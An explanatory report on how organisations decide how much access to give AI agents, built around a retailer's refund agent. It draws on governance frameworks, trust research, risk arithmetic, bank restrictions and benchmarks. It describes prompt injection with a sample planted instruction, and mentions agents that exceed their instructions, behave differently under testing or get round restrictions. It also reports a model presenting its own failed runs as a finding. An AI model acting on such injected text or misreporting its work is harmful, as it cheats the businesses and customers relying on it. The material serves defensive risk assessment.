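# Deciding how much access to give an AI system, and when not to trust it

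## What it means to trust an AI system with access

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and deal with internal IT requests. An agent can do this work only if someone gives it access, meaning data it can read and tools and systems it can use. Someone also has to decide how much access to give, who checks the agent's actions and when to take the access away. These decisions are partly a matter of computer security, but they also draw on decades of research into how people rely on machines and on an older argument about what trust is.

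Suppose a retailer wants an agent to issue its refunds, about 50,000 a year. The agent looks up each order, compares the customer's complaint with the returns policy, and pays or refuses. The manager in charge has to decide whether the agent may read only the order under discussion, the customer's whole history, or the full customer database. The manager also has to decide what the agent may change: it could write a recommendation into a ticket for a clerk, send money only to the original card, or send money to any account the customer names. Someone also has to decide who checks the agent's work. At two minutes per refund, checking every one would take a person about 1,670 hours a year, which is close to a full-time job and probably the work the retailer wanted to hand over.

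### What an agent is made of

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an AI agent. The central part is a language model, which interprets requests and chooses what to do, often by planning a series of steps. Written instructions set out its role and limits; the refund agent's would include the returns policy. Memory holds information from earlier conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, and protocols standardise those connections. Controls (access restrictions, automated checks and human approvals) surround these parts, and a log records what the agent did.

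The tools matter most for questions of access, because a language model on its own only produces text. When the refund agent "pays" a customer, the model writes a short structured request naming an order and an amount, and ordinary software carries it out. The retailer can program that software to refuse certain requests, whatever the model writes.

### Access and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its autonomy is how much it decides and acts without human involvement, which depends on how tightly its instructions constrain it and how often a person steps in. People who call an agent "powerful" often don't say which they mean. One of IMDA's example agents can search and read any file to diagnose a software fault without supervision,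 but cannot change anything. Another has a larger action-space but less autonomy. It can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure.

The same distinction applies to refunds. An agent that reads orders all night and leaves recommendations for the morning shift has plenty of autonomy and little access. If it had the payment tool but had to wait for a clerk's approval every time, it would have plenty of access and little autonomy. Some designs make access hard to define. A "computer use" agent operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, so it can reach whatever the logged-in account can. A refund agent running on a clerk's desktop would have the clerk's access, including to pages that have nothing to do with refunds.

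*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It holds the model and its tools fixed and varies only the user's role, from operator at the lowest level of autonomy to observer at the highest. In the paper, the user is whoever makes the request, which for refunds would be the customer. Customers approving their own refunds would be a weak check, so in the table the user is a clerk at the retailer.

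| Clerk's role | What the clerk controls | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | All planning and decisions; the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the case and asks the agent to summarise the order history or draft a reply |
| Collaborator | A share of the work, with the power to edit the agent's part or take it over | The agent works through plain returns while the clerk takes the disputed ones, and the clerk can grab any case back |
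| Consultant | Feedback and direction, without a direct takeover | The agent runs the case but asks the clerk whether a scratched lamp counts as damaged |
| Approver | Sign-off on consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck | The agent decides every case and waits for a yes before it pays more than $200 |
| Observer | An emergency off-switch | The agent pays or refuses on its own; the clerk can read the log and shut it down |

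The retailer does not have to move down the table just because its model becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues note that a very capable agent can still consult its user before each action, and that a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. They are also wary of the approver's role, because approvers lose interest and start to rubber-stamp requests. An agent that needs only one easy click to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

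### Trust and trustworthiness

Much of the research on trust at work starts from a definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the thing they rely on. An AI system's trustworthiness is how reliably it does what people rely on it to do, within its limits, in a given setting. A retailer can trust an agent that is not trustworthy, or refuse to trust one that is. Trusting is also distinct from actually taking a risk. In the paper's model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation.

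They trace judgements of trustworthiness to three factors. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so they insist that "do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds "to do what?". Benevolence is the other party's wish to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles you find acceptable. The three can vary separately. A kind mentor who does not understand office politics can still wreck a protégé's career.

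Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed the research on people and automated systems and gave each factor in trusting a colleague a counterpart for automation. Ability corresponds to performance (what the automation does), integrity to process (how it works), and benevolence to purpose (why its designers built it).

Performance is the easiest basis for trust to apply to an AI agent. The retailer can count correct refunds, but as with a person, that count is evidence only about refunds, because an agent that applies the returns policy well may be hopeless at spotting fraud. Process is harder to apply. Lee and See expected operators to trust automation whose algorithms they could understand, but nobody can yet read a large language model's computation the way an engineer reads the code of a pump controller. The retailer can read the agent's instructions and log, but can learn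 less from them about how the agent works. Purpose applies indirectly, since Lee and See wrote that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. IMDA gives an example close to the retailer's case, in which a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both agents are working as designed, but they were set up for different ends, and a retailer that looked only at the support agent's error rate could miss this.

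Philosophers dispute whether the remaining parts, benevolence and integrity in the full sense, can apply to software at all. Mayer and colleagues limited their theory to parties that people perceive as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can have confidence in an AI system, judge it competent and be vulnerable to it, but that this is only reliance. For Ryan, trust also requires the possibility of betrayal and a trustee who acts from goodwill or a commitment to the relationship. Ryan also worries that calling the machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

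On the other side, Simion and Kelp argue that an artefact can have obligations of a sort, which come from its function, and that it is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet them. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, are not convinced, but they leave open whether an AI system could ever be a proper object of trust. They note that AI developers are also split. Anthropic writes about its model Claude much as one would about a person, while the safety case for Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" depends on the system having no agency. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a system like Bengio's could be reliable in the way a calculator is, but could not be honest or dishonest.

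*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, found that people rated its ability, integrity and benevolence separately. People who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three, and the link was strongest for ability (a coefficient of 0.65, against 0.36 for benevolence). Seeing the assistant as personlike had a further link with benevolence (0.34), but no significant link with ability or integrity. The study measured associations, not causes, but it gives a retailer reason to hesitate before giving the refund agent a first name and a warm manner. Customers or clerks may conclude that the agent is on their side, and that impression is no evidence of whether it gets refunds right.

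People can decide how much access to give an AI system without settling the dispute over trust. They need only the thin sense of trust, which is the willingness of a person or organisation to rely on a system when its failure would harm them. Ryan's point about responsibility still holds in this sense. If the agent pays the wrong person, the retailer is responsible.

### Calibrated trust

Trust in this sense is still an attitude, which Lee and See distinguish from reliance, a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found students who had little faith in AI answers but used them heavily anyway. One called AI terrible at mathematics but explained that nothing else was available at two in the morning. A clerk with 200 refunds in the queue may also rely on an AI system despite having little trust in it.

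Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness for the task at hand. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, and undertrust is relying on it less. Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected the automated controllers and the mills lost part of the benefit they had paid for.

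Lee and See add that trust should match a system's capability in each function, not only overall, and should change when circumstances do. A refund agent might nearly always be right about claims of wrong sizes, but much less often about claims that a parcel never arrived, where the customer's word is the main evidence. A manager who trusts it at 95% on both trusts it too much on missing parcels and too little on sizes. The right level of trust may also change suddenly if the supplier replaces the underlying model.

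What it means to trust an AI system also depends on what happens to its output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers a single software patch written by an agent. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main concern is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same patch without review, the main concern becomes how severe a failure would be, because nobody will notice a subtle error until the software breaks in use. The same difference applies to a refund decision, depending on whether a clerk reads it or it moves money directly, even when the agent's reasoning is identical.

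### Two ways to make access acceptable

IMDA treats risk as a function of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. An organisation can therefore make access acceptable by showing that failure is unlikely, or by limiting the harm a failure can do. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If the refund agent can send any amount to any account, its blast radius includes everything in the retailer's payment account. The payment software could instead accept refunds only to the original card, never above the price of the order, and never more than $10,000 a day in total. With about 137 refunds a day, that cap allows an average of $73 each. The retailer could then lose at most $10,000 in a day, or $70,000 in a week if nobody notices.

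The first route, showing that failure is unlikely, is harder than it looks. An agent that gets one refund in a thousand wrong will get about 50 wrong in a year, yet a test on 500 typical cases would probably find no errors. Some customers will also attack the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent reads to divert it from its user's task. A complaint about a kettle might contain a line telling the agent that the sender is a store manager and that it should refund the last ten orders to a new card. The retailer's instructions and the customer's message both reach the model as text, and the model may act on the wrong one. The retailer cannot keep such text away from the agent, because the agent's job is to read messages from strangers. A low error rate on honest complaints is therefore poor evidence of how the agent will handle messages written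 to deceive it.

Checking the second route is more like checking ordinary software. The card rule and the daily cap are a few lines of code. An engineer can read them, then try to send $10,001, or a refund to a different card, and see whether the payment system blocks it. The result does not depend on how the model reasons, whether an attacker has manipulated it, or which model the supplier ships next month. IMDA recommends deterministic limits like these for much the same reason. A model can still call a tool that its written instructions tell it not to use, unless an access control blocks the call. Where an organisation has only the weaker kind of limit, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

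Limiting the damage an agent can do is often easier than establishing how it will behave, but not always. A limit prevents only the harms its author thought of. The $10,000 cap does not stop the agent from emailing one customer's address to another, so the blast radius has to include what the agent can read as well as what it can pay. The cap also doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and if those refusals fall mostly on one group of people, the total damage could be large even if every payment follows the rules. Engineers also misconfigure limits, and computer use agents are hard to restrict. Limits can also make an agent less useful. The surest way to stop wrong payments is to withhold the payment tool, but then the agent cannot issue refunds. Some risk remains after every limit, and the retailer still needs evidence about the agent's behaviour to judge whether that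 risk is tolerable, but it needs much less evidence when the most it can lose in payments in a day is $10,000.

Limits also make it harder to learn whether an agent can be trusted. Mayer and colleagues observed that strong controls can hold back the growth of trust between people, because good conduct may be only a response to the controls. In their terms, a retailer that checks and caps everything is cooperating with its agent without trusting it. A year without problems under the card rule is weak evidence about where the agent would send money without the rule, and it is even weaker if the retailer never logged the payments that the software refused.

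## Deciding which tasks to hand over and which to keep

The retailer can hand over some of its 50,000 refunds and keep the rest. Some refunds don't need an agent. If a warehouse scanner has logged an unopened parcel inside the 30-day return window, a few lines of ordinary software can issue the refund, with no risk of a language model misreading the case. IMDA also advises that fixed workflows serve some tasks better than agents do. An agent is more useful when someone has to read and judge, as with a complaint that a lamp arrived scratched. A wrong decision could do much more harm in some of those cases than in others.

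### What makes a task risky

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, from May 2026, lists ten risk factors, five for impact and five for likelihood.

| Factor | What raises the risk | In the refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use | Work that tolerates few errors, or many business processes that depend on the agent | It moves money, and its refusals can leave customers out of pocket |
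| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with memory that lasts between sessions | It reads names, addresses and purchases |
| External systems | Connections through which the agent could leak data or overload someone else's service | It sends requests to a payment company |
| Scope of actions | Power to change things as well as read them, and many tools instead of a few | It might have one payment tool, or a clerk's whole desktop |
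| Reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo | The retailer can cancel store credit but cannot recall money from a stranger's account |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Freedom to plan the work instead of following a procedure | The returns policy covers plain cases; disputed ones need judgement |
| Task complexity | More steps, and harder analysis at each one | A wrong size is simple, a missing parcel is not |
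| External systems | Exposure to material that outsiders control | Every complaint comes from outside |
| Outside provider | An agent that another company builds or runs, with limited visibility | The supplier may change the model |
| System complexity | Several agents that interact, or feedback loops | A fraud agent may act on the refund agent's notes |

External systems appear twice because a connection can cause problems in both directions. A stranger's message can come in and mislead the agent, and a customer's address can leak out. Cutting one connection may therefore lower both the chance of a failure and the harm it would do.

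IMDA does not weight the factors, and one factor can make another more serious. Reading messages from strangers is a minor risk if an agent can only sort them into folders, but a serious one if it can also make payments. To find such combinations, IMDA recommends threat modelling (working out the specific steps an attacker might take) and taint tracing (following untrusted data through the system). The retailer would trace the text of a complaint from the inbox to the model, and then to every tool the model can call. If the text can influence a payment, the retailer should look at that payment more closely than at anything else the agent does.

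### Putting a price on mistakes

An expected loss combines likelihood and impact in one figure. It is the average the retailer would lose per year over many similar years:

**expected loss per year = actions per year × chance of a harmful error × cost of each error**

If the agent makes one error in every 1,000 refunds, the retailer should expect 50 errors a year from 50,000 refunds. That same error rate would cost $1,000 a year if each error is a small overpayment that costs $20 to reverse, but $200,000 if each sends $4,000 to someone the retailer will never find.

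The cost of an error also determines how accurate the agent has to be. If a clerk costs $25 an hour, the agent could save roughly $42,000 a year by taking over all 1,670 hours of refund work. Errors that cost $20 each would cancel that saving if the agent got about one refund in 24 wrong, while errors that cost $4,000 each would cancel it at about one in 4,800. These limits ignore the agent's running costs and assume that clerks never make mistakes. A retailer that knows its clerks' error rate should count only the errors the agent makes beyond that rate.

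Real errors would vary in cost. If 49 of the 50 cost $20 each and the other costs $4,000, the total is $4,980, and the $4,000 error accounts for 80% of it. The average is about $100, although no actual error costs that much or close to it. The retailer would gain more from finding the one kind of refund that can go wrong by $4,000 than from making the agent slightly more accurate on everything.

Averages are even less informative about rare disasters. Suppose that giving the agent the full customer database creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a theft that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, the same as for fifty $20 mistakes. The retailer can budget for the mistakes, but the theft could bankrupt it. The theft has only about a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years, so the accounts will probably show no loss from it. An insurer with thousands of such clients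 can go by the average, but a single retailer has to consider whether it could survive the loss. It also has to allow for the fact that nobody knows whether the chance is really one in 1,000 or one in 100.

Errors can also arrive in batches, because the same model decides every case. If the 50 errors were independent, the count would fall between about 36 and 64 in most years. But a model update that caused one clause of the returns policy to be misapplied could produce hundreds of errors in a few weeks, followed by several years with few errors, and the long-run average might be the same. A clerk who misapplied the clause would get only that clerk's own cases wrong.

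The formula can also miss harm to other people. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may give up without complaining, and the retailer's accounts will then show a saving. The cost of each error should include the customer's loss.

### Sorting tasks into tiers

Few organisations can fill in the formula before an agent starts work, because they don't know its error rate. Dayos, an AI automation company based in Singapore, sorted its tasks without an error rate. IMDA's case study describes how the company replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a wrong action would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

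About 60% of tickets fell into the lowest tier, which includes password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes an action, the employee who asked confirms or objects, and the agent adjusts the proposal until the ticket closes. Every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning.

The middle tier holds 30% of tickets, including failed connections between systems and updates to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a company's books). For these, the agent checks the logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which are production deployments and changes to security or permissions. Dayos may reconsider some of these once better safeguards have proved effective.

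The lowest tier looks too permissive. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but that is true only of the password itself. An impostor who persuades the agent to reset an employee's password can copy files before anyone notices, and a second reset won't undo the copying. Asking the requester to confirm doesn't help if the requester is the impostor. Access requests also sound similar to the permission changes that Dayos leaves to people. Perhaps the company means requests for harmless things such as a shared calendar, but then the tier should depend on what the employee wants access to.

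The percentages are shares of tickets, so they are a poor guide to where the risk lies. The top 10% may account for most of the possible damage. Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but gives no error rate for any tier. The case is better evidence that a company can sort tasks this way than that Dayos put each task in the right tier.

If refunds happened to divide in the same proportions, the agent would settle 30,000 alone, and clerks would approve its proposals on 15,000 and decide the other 5,000 themselves. At two minutes per refund, the clerks would spend about 670 hours a year instead of 1,670. The hard cases would probably take longer than two minutes, but the retailer would still save most of those 1,000 hours, and the agent would have no role in the 5,000 refunds that worry the retailer most.

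Unlike Dayos, which grades its tickets, MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, grades its agents. It uses five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent may do, what data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Proposed agents at low levels get a light review, those at middle levels go through the company's standard AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to its enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels, so it is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs. It wants that software in place before it enables agents at those levels.

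MSD's approach lets a large company spend its reviewers' time on the agents with the most freedom. But an agent with little freedom can still do important work. MSD uses agents to help produce clinical trial protocols, and a mistake in a protocol could matter a great deal even if the agent only wrote text. A company that grades agents this way still needs to ask Dayos's first question about each job.

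The Singapore bank OCBC uses an AI agent system to help prepare client memos but does not let it make decisions about clients. The memos, prepared at its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, explain where a client's wealth came from. The agent system extracts information from tax submissions, property documents and company reports, then drafts the memo and checks it. The system starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and it cannot accept a client or approve credit. Staff check the assessment of the documents and validate the final memo.

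An agent that can only give advice can't act on its own mistakes, but a reviewer may still act on them. For example, a draft that leaves out an unexplained dividend could mislead a reviewer who skips the source documents. The agent also has to read clients' tax records to give advice, so the bank accepts a privacy risk even though the agent never makes decisions.

### Scoring an action by its worst feature

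OCBC's agent does well on reversibility and badly on confidentiality. An organisation that scores tasks has to combine such results somehow, and averaging them is the obvious method. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, take the highest score instead:

**risk = maximum of (confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)**

Confidentiality is how sensitive the data is, irreversibility is how hard it would be to put things back as they were, and scope is how far the damage could spread. The two methods can give different answers about which of two actions is riskier, as these invented scores for the refund agent show.

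| Proposed action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a customer's file that contains a passport scan | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| Refund $60 to the original card | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.5 |

The refund is the riskier action under averaging, but opening the file is much riskier under the maximum rule. If the retailer sends everything above 0.6 to a clerk, the agent can do both under averaging but can't open the file under the maximum rule. The maximum gives the better answer in this case. Averaging offsets the sensitivity of the passport because reading changes nothing, but a leaked passport scan is just as harmful if the original file is intact.

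The maximum rule has weaknesses too. It considers only the highest score, so an action that scores 0.5 on all three features gets the same result as one that scores 0.5 on one and zero on the others. It also assumes that the scales match, so that 0.9 for confidentiality is about as bad as 0.9 for irreversibility, and someone has to decide what those numbers mean.

Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the risk score and bring it in at the next step. They give the agent a trust score, which reflects how reliable its information is and how safe its plan looks, and divide it by the risk score. The action goes ahead if the ratio is high, goes to a person if it is middling, and is blocked if it is low.

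Their example is the Doubao AI Phone. In December 2025, users reportedly found their WeChat and Alipay accounts frozen after the phone's agent tapped the screen faster than a person could to buy tickets. Shi and colleagues give the agent's plan a trust score of 0.18 and the action a risk score of 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, far below their threshold of 1.2, so their system would have blocked the action. They chose those scores already knowing about the incident, so the example shows how the arithmetic works, but not that the rule would have caught the problem in advance.

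Trust cannot exceed 1, so at a threshold of 1.2 no action with a risk above about 0.83 can run on its own. Even if the agent had a perfect record, the retailer would still need a person to open the passport file. Under an expected-loss calculation, by contrast, a small enough chance of error makes almost any action acceptable.

The retailer could use both, first applying the maximum rule to set aside the tasks it will keep, then using expected loss to check whether automating the others is worthwhile. The maximum rule is good at picking out tasks that one bad feature makes too dangerous to hand over, even when nobody can estimate the chance of an error, but it tends to miss small harms that happen often. If the agent got one refund in ten wrong at $20 each, the errors would cost $100,000 a year, although no single refund would have a high score.

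### Two decisions to refuse

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reported that the restriction covers logging in to customers' accounts and acting in them. It affects personal assistants that people use for everyday tasks, such as Meta's Muse. According to *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026), outside agents may not move customers' money or pay their bills. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks.

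The bank objects partly to how the agents get in. A spokesperson told Hong that JPMorgan blocks third-party agents that try to reach accounts by obtaining customers' login details, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online. The bank did not choose the agent and cannot inspect it. If the bank cannot distinguish the agent from the customer, it cannot give the agent a lower payment limit. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI* calls for rules that apply wherever data travels, an audit trail, and the same standard for vendors, and an agent using a customer's password would struggle to meet any of these requirements.

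There is less public evidence that customers' agents have misbehaved. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, but notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Hong also mentions a criminal campaign in which AI agents allegedly stole more than 600,000 card records. Those agents were working for thieves, so the case is little evidence of whether a customer's own assistant would pay the wrong bill. Still, a bank does not need to wait for a proven loss before refusing an action it could neither limit nor easily reverse.

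JPMorgan also has commercial reasons to control access to its accounts. PYMNTS, a payments news site, compares the ban to the bank's 2025 dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, which ended with an agreement on paid access to data. 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report on the restrictions, describes another possible motive. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that agents might keep moving customers' money from accounts that pay about 0.1% interest to ones that pay 3.3% to 5%. Banks rely on those cheap deposits to fund loans. The head of Wells Fargo said the worry was overblown because customers can already switch accounts online.

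JPMorgan doesn't object to autonomous agents as such, either. In June, InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) reported that the bank planned to introduce more powerful in-house agents later in the year. Dimon said in October that "we're building tools to do that too", but he had just been talking about protecting customers, so the remark is weak evidence that the bank is building a rival to Muse.

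Some financial companies accept outside agents with narrower access, which offers one test of the security argument. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, but users had to approve trades and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. The broker Charles Schwab plans to let outside models see balances and research but not make transfers, according to 中财网. It also promotes its own assistant.

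JPMorgan seems to be moving the same way with cards. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November that the bank was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them. By December it was discussing direct card integrations with technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). A bank would want to replace shared card numbers with a connection it controls if it were worried about security or wanted to set the commercial terms. Both motives are probably at work, but the security reasons alone justify the ban on borrowed passwords.

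Anthropic faced a different decision in April 2026 because it had to consider what a model might do in other people's systems. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Anthropic judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high to ship. In American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, Dimon gave a similar assessment of the model. The retailer can cap its own agent at $10,000, but a developer that releases a model widely cannot ensure that every customer sets a sensible cap.

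Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defenders secure critical systems and safeguards improve. By this reasoning, an unchanged model can become safe enough to release because the systems around it have become harder to damage. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not say how secure those systems must be, so an outsider could not tell when the condition had been met. The decision to wait is easier to defend than any exact point for ending the wait, because a company can release a withheld model later but cannot undo damage people have already done with it.

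### Caution and the cost of waiting

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is much more cautious about deployment. The directorate wrote it with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want organisations to consider simpler solutions first, including dropping a low-value process.

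Taken literally, this advice would rule out the refund agent, which handles personal data and money. In one of the agencies' scenarios, which resembles the retailer's case, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments. The advice would also rule out OCBC's memo-drafting system, because rich clients' tax records are very sensitive. It might rule out Dayos's password resets too.

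The advice is hard to apply because the agencies don't make clear whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after the organisation limits what the agent can do. A refund agent with access to the whole payment account is high-risk by either definition. One that can only return up to $60 to the original card is arguably low-risk, but it still reads customers' addresses. The agencies also don't compare the agent's risks with those of the clerks who would otherwise do the work, who also make mistakes and are deceived by attackers.

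Even so, the advice suits an organisation that knows very little about its agent, because it doesn't require an estimate of the error rate. The agencies have reasons to distrust early estimates. They point out that standards and security tools for agents are still immature, and that agents may behave differently during testing. A company that can't reliably estimate how likely its agent is to make an error is better off starting with tasks where even a wrong estimate would do little harm.

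Anthropic argues that excessive caution means giving up more as agents learn to do work that once took a person or a whole team. The company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants such access routinely and says its developers are more productive as a result. Anthropic concludes that the trade-off heavily favours adoption, "as long as products can be made safe".

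The argument depends mostly on that condition. Anthropic says that the potential damage grows as models gain capabilities and access, so the downsides of deployment may be growing along with the downsides of waiting. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic sells agents, and it cites its own experience but no figures for its claim about productivity. The general point is still right, because leaving work undone, or leaving it with slow and fallible people, has downsides that are easy to leave out of a risk assessment.

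How much the cost of waiting grows depends on the task. Waiting becomes much more expensive when a software agent can suddenly do a week's work in an afternoon. A better model may also make fewer errors on the retailer's 50,000 refunds, but the number of refunds stays the same, so the agent can still save at most about $42,000 in clerks' time.

Suppose the retailer waits three months to gather more evidence. It will spend about $10,400 on clerks that it might have saved. At an error rate of one in 1,000, waiting will prevent about 12 errors. If each error would have cost $20, the retailer has spent $10,400 to avoid about $250 in losses and should have started sooner. But if each would have been an irrecoverable $4,000 payment, the delay was well worth the money because it avoided about $50,000 in losses. It therefore makes sense to start with plain returns to the original card and keep large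 payments to new accounts with the clerks.

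## Gathering evidence before the system gets any access

The retailer has chosen plain returns, refunded to the original card, as the agent's first job, but it doesn't yet know how often the agent would get them wrong. Before it connects anything to the payment system, it can read public benchmark scores and the developer's safety report, look for tests by outsiders, build its own test, and run the agent on real cases without carrying out its decisions. The later steps in this list tend to give more relevant evidence but take longer, from a minute to look up a benchmark score to weeks for a trial on live cases.

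### Why general scores are not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, an AI research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The index helps track progress over time, but a single number hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that chose a programming agent by the overall score would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

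Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on this work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Someone relying on the index would not have expected this gap, because the two models roughly tied on it. None of the six models compared met the employee standard on any task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round in October used only 11 tasks. With so few tasks, the size of a gap depends a good deal on which ones Epoch picked.

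*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests why models' benchmark results differ from their performance on real work. Benchmark designers often want to measure progress over older models rather than compare models with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. The score on real work is the share of grading criteria that the output met, so a model can score 65% without producing a single piece of work that Epoch would accept. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with such a tight limit on output length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

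OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of how well models operate a computer, sounds closer to refund work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and lists updating customer records as one of its abilities. But the retailer can't tell from the score whether a typical failure is a half-finished form or a change to the wrong customer's record. The score could also understate how well the model would handle refunds, because the benchmark's tasks took it roughly 40 minutes each.

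Results from one company's real work can vary just as widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An average of the two rates would misrepresent how well agents did either job. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) covered the same results, but its headline makes them sound better than they are, since an agent with that record fails at about one monitoring task in five.

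OpenAI also found that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents. A similar change could mislead the retailer. Suppose an agent gets 98% of plain returns right and 80% of disputed ones. If clerks give it equal numbers of each, it will be right 89% of the time. If they learn to keep most disputed cases for themselves, so that these make up only a tenth of the agent's work, its success rate will rise to about 96% even though the agent has not improved. A supplier that quotes a success rate from another shop should therefore explain which cases that shop's staff kept for themselves.

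### What developers and outsiders can test

A developer's safety report deals more with what a model does when a task gives it a chance to misbehave. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI picked computer tasks likely to provoke bad behaviour and reports that the model caused fewer bad outcomes than any other frontier model it tested. To compare the models fairly, it ran them without the automatic review and confirmation rules that users of its own products normally get. The result therefore shows how the models compare, not how often something would go wrong at a refund desk. A retailer that builds its own agent on the model may also lack those protections, which would make this result more relevant than one obtained with them. OpenAI also sells the model, and it chose both the tests and what to publish.

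Outside testers have less reason to report favorable results, and some test a complete system instead of a model alone. IMDA describes a joint project in which Google and Singapore government agencies tested computer use agents for public services. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether it kept irrelevant personal details out of the forms. In a significant number of cases, it included them. The forms alone would not have explained the mistake, but the testers had also logged the agent's reasoning at each step. The logs showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use all the information it had.

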